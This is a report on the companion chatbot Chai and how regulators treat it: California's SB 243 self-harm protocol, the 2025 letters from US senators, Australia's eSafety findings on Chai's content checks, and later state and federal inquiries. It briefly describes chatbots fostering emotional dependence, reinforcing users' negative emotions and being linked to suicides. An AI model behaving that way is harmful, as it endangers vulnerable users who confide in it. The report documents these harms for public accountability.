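None of the known studies tested Chai. The study of extended conversations included only one companion app, Replika, and the AI Accountability Lab examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. These studies give good reason to expect similar weaknesses in Chai, but they can't establish its failure rate. The only recorded tests of how Chai's characters respond to suicidal users are those journalists ran in 2023, before the current protocol existed.

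### What California's SB 243 requires

Chai's protocol closely follows the wording of a law in its home state. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, applies to any company that offers a companion chatbot to users in California. The governor approved it on 13 October 2025. The law sets no separate start date for its protocol requirement, which therefore took effect on 1 January 2026, the default date for new California statutes.

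Under SB 243, an operator must maintain a protocol for "preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content" before it can let a companion chatbot engage with users. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to crisis services, and the operator must publish the protocol's details on its website. Chai describes its protocol as a way to "prevent the production of self-harm content" and promises a notice "referring the user to crisis service providers". This wording is so close to the law's that Chai probably wrote the passage with the law in mind.

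The law requires a notice when a user expresses "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm", whereas Chai promises one when a user expresses "self-harm intent". Ideation is broader than intent, since someone who writes that they often wish they were dead may have no plan to kill themselves. If Chai's software responds only to intent, it will miss some users whom the law covers, though it may already respond to ideation, in which case only Chai's description needs correcting.

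SB 243 requires little evidence that a protocol works. It does not define the "details" that an operator must publish, so Chai's short description may be enough. Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation, but the law sets no maximum error rate and requires no outside testing. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version required regular independent audits and an annual count of the times a chatbot had brought up suicidal thoughts or actions with a user. That count would have covered cases that a scan of user messages can miss.

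The final law contains neither requirement. Instead, from 1 July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis notices they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. The number of notices will be hard to interpret, because a high number could mean that many users are in distress, that the scanner is thorough or that it reacts to fiction. The count will also exclude users the scanner missed.

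SB 243 also lets people sue if a violation injures them. They can recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, as well as legal fees. Chai's cap on damages does not apply to injuries to life or health. But the law requires an operator to maintain a protocol and does not expressly require the protocol to work every time. A claimant whom the scanner missed might therefore have to show that Chai's protocol was inadequate or that the company did not follow it.

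## What US senators and Australia's regulator asked Chai

SB 243 requires Chai to publish a self-harm protocol, but not to disclose how many people work on safety or what data its models were trained on. Two Democratic US senators, Alex Padilla of California and Peter Welch of Vermont, asked about both in a letter to William Beauchamp at Chai on 2 April 2025, before the law passed. They sent matching letters to Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, and to Luka, which makes Replika. Steve Padilla, who introduced SB 243 in California's legislature, is a different politician (KQED, *AI Companions Can Be a Seductive Risk for Teens*).

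### The letters of April 2025

In their letter to Chai, which the Office of Senator Padilla (2025) published, the senators described how they thought companion chatbots cause harm. The chatbots are always available and give users "synthetic attention" through expressive messages, agreeable replies, generated selfies and voice calls, so users come to feel close to them and place "unearned trust" in them. Users then confide in them about their moods, relationships and mental health, sometimes including suicidal thoughts, which the senators considered chatbots "wholly unqualified" to discuss. The senators worried most about children, teenagers and people with mental illness, who might not realise they were talking to a machine.

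The senators said these harms were not speculative and pointed to at least two suicides since 2023 that followed long conversations with chatbots. One was a 14-year-old boy in Florida who had used Character.AI. The other was probably the Belgian man who had used Chai, though the senators did not mention him in their letter to the company. Two deaths show that the danger is real, but not how common it is. There is broader evidence that young people confide in chatbots. In an Australian survey reported by eSafety, 22% of children who had used an AI assistant or companion had chatted with it about feelings or challenges in their lives. Most of them had used general assistants, however, so the figure is weak evidence of how a companion's affection affects children.

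The senators also wrote that the average user spends about 60 to 90 minutes a day with these chatbots. They gave no source, and KQED quotes the same figure from the letters to all three companies, so it is not specific to Chai. The figure also covers users in general, although the senators cited it in a sentence about young people.

They asked Chai four things:

- which safety measures it had used, past and present, when each began, and what tests or studies showed about its effect
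- what data it used to train its models, and how this affected the chance of users meeting age-inappropriate or sensitive themes
- who made decisions about safety, how many people worked on it and when Chai hired them, with separate figures for strategic hires, line staff and contractors
- how it protected the wellbeing of people who enforce its rules, label data or test its models, since that work can expose them to disturbing material

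The published passages of the letters match except for the product name. The senators wrote to Chai about apps "including Chai", while the version Harrison Dupré quotes in *Senators Demand Safety Records from AI Chatbot Apps as Controversy Grows* has "including Character.AI". The questions were therefore general, with nothing about Chai's user-made characters or its crisis notice. The senators addressed Chai's own record only in a press release, Office of Senator Welch's *Welch, Padilla Probe AI Chatbot Apps on Safeguards for Children* (2025), where they acknowledged that Chai had added crisis features but called their reliability unclear.

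Character.AI's head of communications said the company was in contact with both senators' offices, according to CNN's *Senators demand information from AI companion apps following kids’ safety concerns, lawsuits* (2025). Chai and Luka did not immediately respond to CNN's request for comment. Chai may still have replied to the senators in private, but no reply is public.

Nothing obliged Chai to reply. The senators asked for "prompt responses" but set no deadline. Only committees and subcommittees can issue subpoenas, and neither senator chaired one because both were Democrats in a Republican-led Senate. Harrison Dupré called the letter "exploratory". Even senators who run hearings can be refused. In September 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, turned down an opportunity to testify about chatbots, according to *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI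 Chatbot Policies* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office.

### Australia's compulsory questions

On 16 October 2025, Australia's regulator, eSafety, gave transparency notices to Chai, Character Technologies, Chub AI and Glimpse.AI, the maker of Nomi. eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* cites section 56(2) of the Online Safety Act 2021, which lets the regulator require a one-off report on how a company meets the Basic Online Safety Expectations, the government's standards for keeping Australians safe online. eSafety warned that companies could face court proceedings and penalties of up to A$825,000 a day if they did not comply.

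Those penalties are for failing to report, not for having poor safeguards. Nomi and Chub AI told the regulator they had no dedicated safety staff, and an honest answer like that complies with a notice. eSafety also stressed that choosing these four companies did not mean it was more concerned about them than about others.

eSafety published the findings, which cover July to September 2025, on 23 March 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published interim findings concerning Chai Research (Chai) compliance* (2026) calls them interim and expects a full report in May. This looks like a misreading, because the report eSafety had planned for May was its survey of children, which Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) presented in August in *Talking to machines*. The March findings only summarize Chai's answers, with some sensitive details withheld by the regulator, and no fuller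 account has appeared.

### What Chai checked, and what it did not

On age assurance, Chai reported little beyond app store ratings and users' own statements of their age. It gave more detail about its models, though eSafety published only percentages. Chai said that an outside partner hosted one of its models, which eSafety reports as 11% of the total, so Chai used nine. The table uses that total to convert the other percentages into numbers of models. It covers checks for new child exploitation material, self-harm content and pornography, and leaves out models that eSafety considered irrelevant to each stage.

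| Stage | Relevant models | Chai checked | Partner checked | Nobody checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training data (Chai's proprietary models) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Users' prompts | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Models' outputs | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The two models without prompt checks were probably audio models. eSafety counted audio models as relevant to prompts but not to outputs, and in its key findings on text, image and video models it criticised Chai only over outputs. If the two were audio models, the gap is minor, because this kind of model only reads out text that another model has written.

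The unchecked outputs, which came from the model that the partner hosted, are a bigger problem. Chai said the partner blocked harmful outputs "at the infrastructure level" by checking inputs. But a check on the user's message cannot catch a harmful reply to a harmless message. The findings do not name the partner or give the share of conversations that ran on its model.

Chai used a reward model to score replies from the models it hosted. Scoring can steer a system towards safer replies, but whether it blocks the worst ones depends on how Chai uses the scores, which Chai does not explain in its published answers.

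None of the four companies used sentiment analysis, which estimates whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. Chai said it avoided the method because it was "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling", and instead used a classifier that looks for the goal of a conversation. Chai has a point, since a sad scene in a story can score as very negative when the user is well. eSafety accepts that some methods are poor at detecting intent or coded language, but argues that well-tuned language models can use context to detect when a conversation starts to drift towards self-harm. The disagreement is partly about timing, because a classifier that detects only an intention to self-harm may react later than one that tracks a user's mood over several weeks.

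Chai's answers on self-harm seem inconsistent. eSafety lists Chai among three companies that did not direct users to support when they detected self-harm in a prompt. Yet Chai also told the regulator that it passed such messages to a different model, which provided "resources and de-escalation". Timing may explain the conflict, because Chai said it was still "rolling out" a system to refuse and redirect these messages. Chai's failure to mention the crisis notice of 2023 is harder to explain. The notice had presumably lapsed by late 2025, unless Chai left it out of a report it was legally required to make.

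Chai did not warn users who asked for child sexual abuse material that they might be committing a crime. It also did not state that it reported such material to the police or to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects these reports in the US. US companies must report child sexual abuse material as soon as they find it, so if Chai did not, that could be a legal failing as well as a safety problem. eSafety wrote in its press release that Chai did not report the material, but the findings show only that Chai did not state that it did. Chai may have made reports without mentioning them.

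### Changes, duties and penalties

Chai said it had made or planned three changes since the notice: ending free chat in Australia, redirecting prompts linked to certain harms in real time, and upgrading its system for user reports. Two of the other companies took stronger steps to protect children. Chub AI withdrew from Australia, while Character.AI introduced age checks there and closed its chats to users under 18.

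The notice may not have been the main reason free chat ended, because most of Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes took effect a day later. The codes require companion chatbots to provide crisis and mental health information. Failing to refer users to support, an embarrassing answer in 2025, could therefore put Chai in breach of an enforceable code in 2026. A company that breaches a direction to comply risks civil penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

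Australia's Parliament later passed a broader law, establishing a Digital Duty of Care, on 25 November 2026, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026). Mills (2026), in *AI Emotional Dependence Ban for Kids Passes in Australia*, put the maximum penalty in the October bill at A$109.2 million. The lower house had also added an amendment on chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage children to depend on them. It would not stop children from using chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. The amendment addresses much the same attachment that Padilla and Welch described. If the final law kept it, Chai would have a legal duty in Australia on a matter the senators could only ask about.

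In November 2026, eSafety Commissioner Julie Inman Grant argued that companies' policies and assurances could not establish whether their safeguards work, and called for stronger powers to examine systems independently, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*. Her criticism also applies to her own office's findings on Chai, which are untested.

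### How far the senators' questions now have answers

**Safety measures.** Chai has disclosed many safety measures but no results for any of them. It told eSafety that it red-teams every model before release and regularly afterwards, meaning that testers try to provoke harmful replies. When the tests expose a failure, Chai retrains its safety classifiers. The only measures with known start dates are the end of free chat and the crisis notice of March 2023.

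The regulator asked for the error rate of each tool. Chai answered only with "high", "medium" or "low", and gave no confidence scores because its systems often produce a yes-or-no result or follow rules of thumb. That is a fair reason for having no confidence scores, but it doesn't justify withholding error rates, which a company can measure by having people label a sample of messages and counting the tool's mistakes. Chai also tracks how often users hold conversations on prohibited topics, so it has at least some of the figures the senators wanted.

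**Training data.** Chai fine-tunes its models on users' conversations, after classifiers have removed harmful content. During fine-tuning it also uses a "Family Friendly Score" to penalise toxic replies. It said it does not train on images. In these answers, Chai did not identify the data it first used to build its own models. Five of the nine models began as other companies' commercial products, and eSafety notes that a company using such models may not know what data went into them. The senators were mainly concerned with how the data affect a user's chance of encountering sensitive themes, and Chai has published nothing on that.

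The only public figure for the size of Chai's safety team is the equivalent of 6.5 staff in September 2025. Character.AI reported 37 and counted contractors, employed moderators, engineers and other staff separately. Chai's total combines engineers with moderators, and employees with contractors, so it lacks the breakdown the senators requested. Chai has not publicly said who is responsible for safety decisions or when it hired the team.

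**Staff welfare.** This question remains entirely unanswered. eSafety did not list it among the subjects of its notices, and Chai does not discuss it in its Safety Center. Chai's moderators and testers handle disturbing material, including the confirmed reports of self-harm and child exploitation. Because the team is so small, a few people probably see most of it.

### Later inquiries in the United States

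In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and sent companies orders they had to answer. Tech Policy Press' *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) counts seven providers and names Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI, Character.AI, Snap and xAI. The seventh was Meta's Instagram, so Chai did not have to answer. Alex Padilla returned to the subject in October, when he and Schiff wrote to the FTC about the risks of chatbots (*Letter from Sens Schiff and Padilla to FTC Chairman Ferguson*, 2025).

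Several later letters from Congress also left Chai out:

- Two senior Republican senators wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Character.AI in the autumn of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate GOP Escalates Probe Into AI Companies Over Youth Safety* (2025).
- On 16 December 2025 Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and colleagues sent letters to eight companies, which Office of Senator Britt's *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (2025) lists.
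- In July 2026 Mark Kelly and Kirsten Gillibrand asked nine companies about older users, according to Office of Senator Kelly's *Kelly, Gillibrand Press AI Companies to Strengthen Protections for Seniors*.

Luka and Character Technologies, which had received the April 2025 letter along with Chai, were on the last two lists. None of the senators explained why Chai was missing. It may be less well known in Washington, since Character.AI faced lawsuits from American families and the best-documented death linked to Chai happened in Belgium.

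In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general wrote to Chai and other AI companies, promising to use "every facet" of their authority to protect children (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). On 9 December, a group of attorneys general wrote again, this time to 13 companies, and asked each to commit to 16 safeguards by 16 January 2026 (Iowa Attorney General, 2025).

The attorneys general wanted companies to separate decisions about model safety from revenue goals, name the executives responsible, and let outsiders audit their models. They also warned that training on human feedback, which Chai had used for the model behind Eliza, can reinforce users' negative emotions. Like the senators' letter, theirs did not require a reply, but the attorneys general can sue under state law and warned that weak safeguards might violate it. Chai has not published a response.

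US states have taken their strongest action against Character.AI. After its maker entered bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general demanded protections for users in any sale of the business, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports that by late November, 42 were trying to stop the sale of users' chats. The case is relevant to Chai's users because Chai's licence to their content is also transferable. As of early December 2026, neither the FTC, eSafety nor any US state was publicly known to have sued or penalised Chai.
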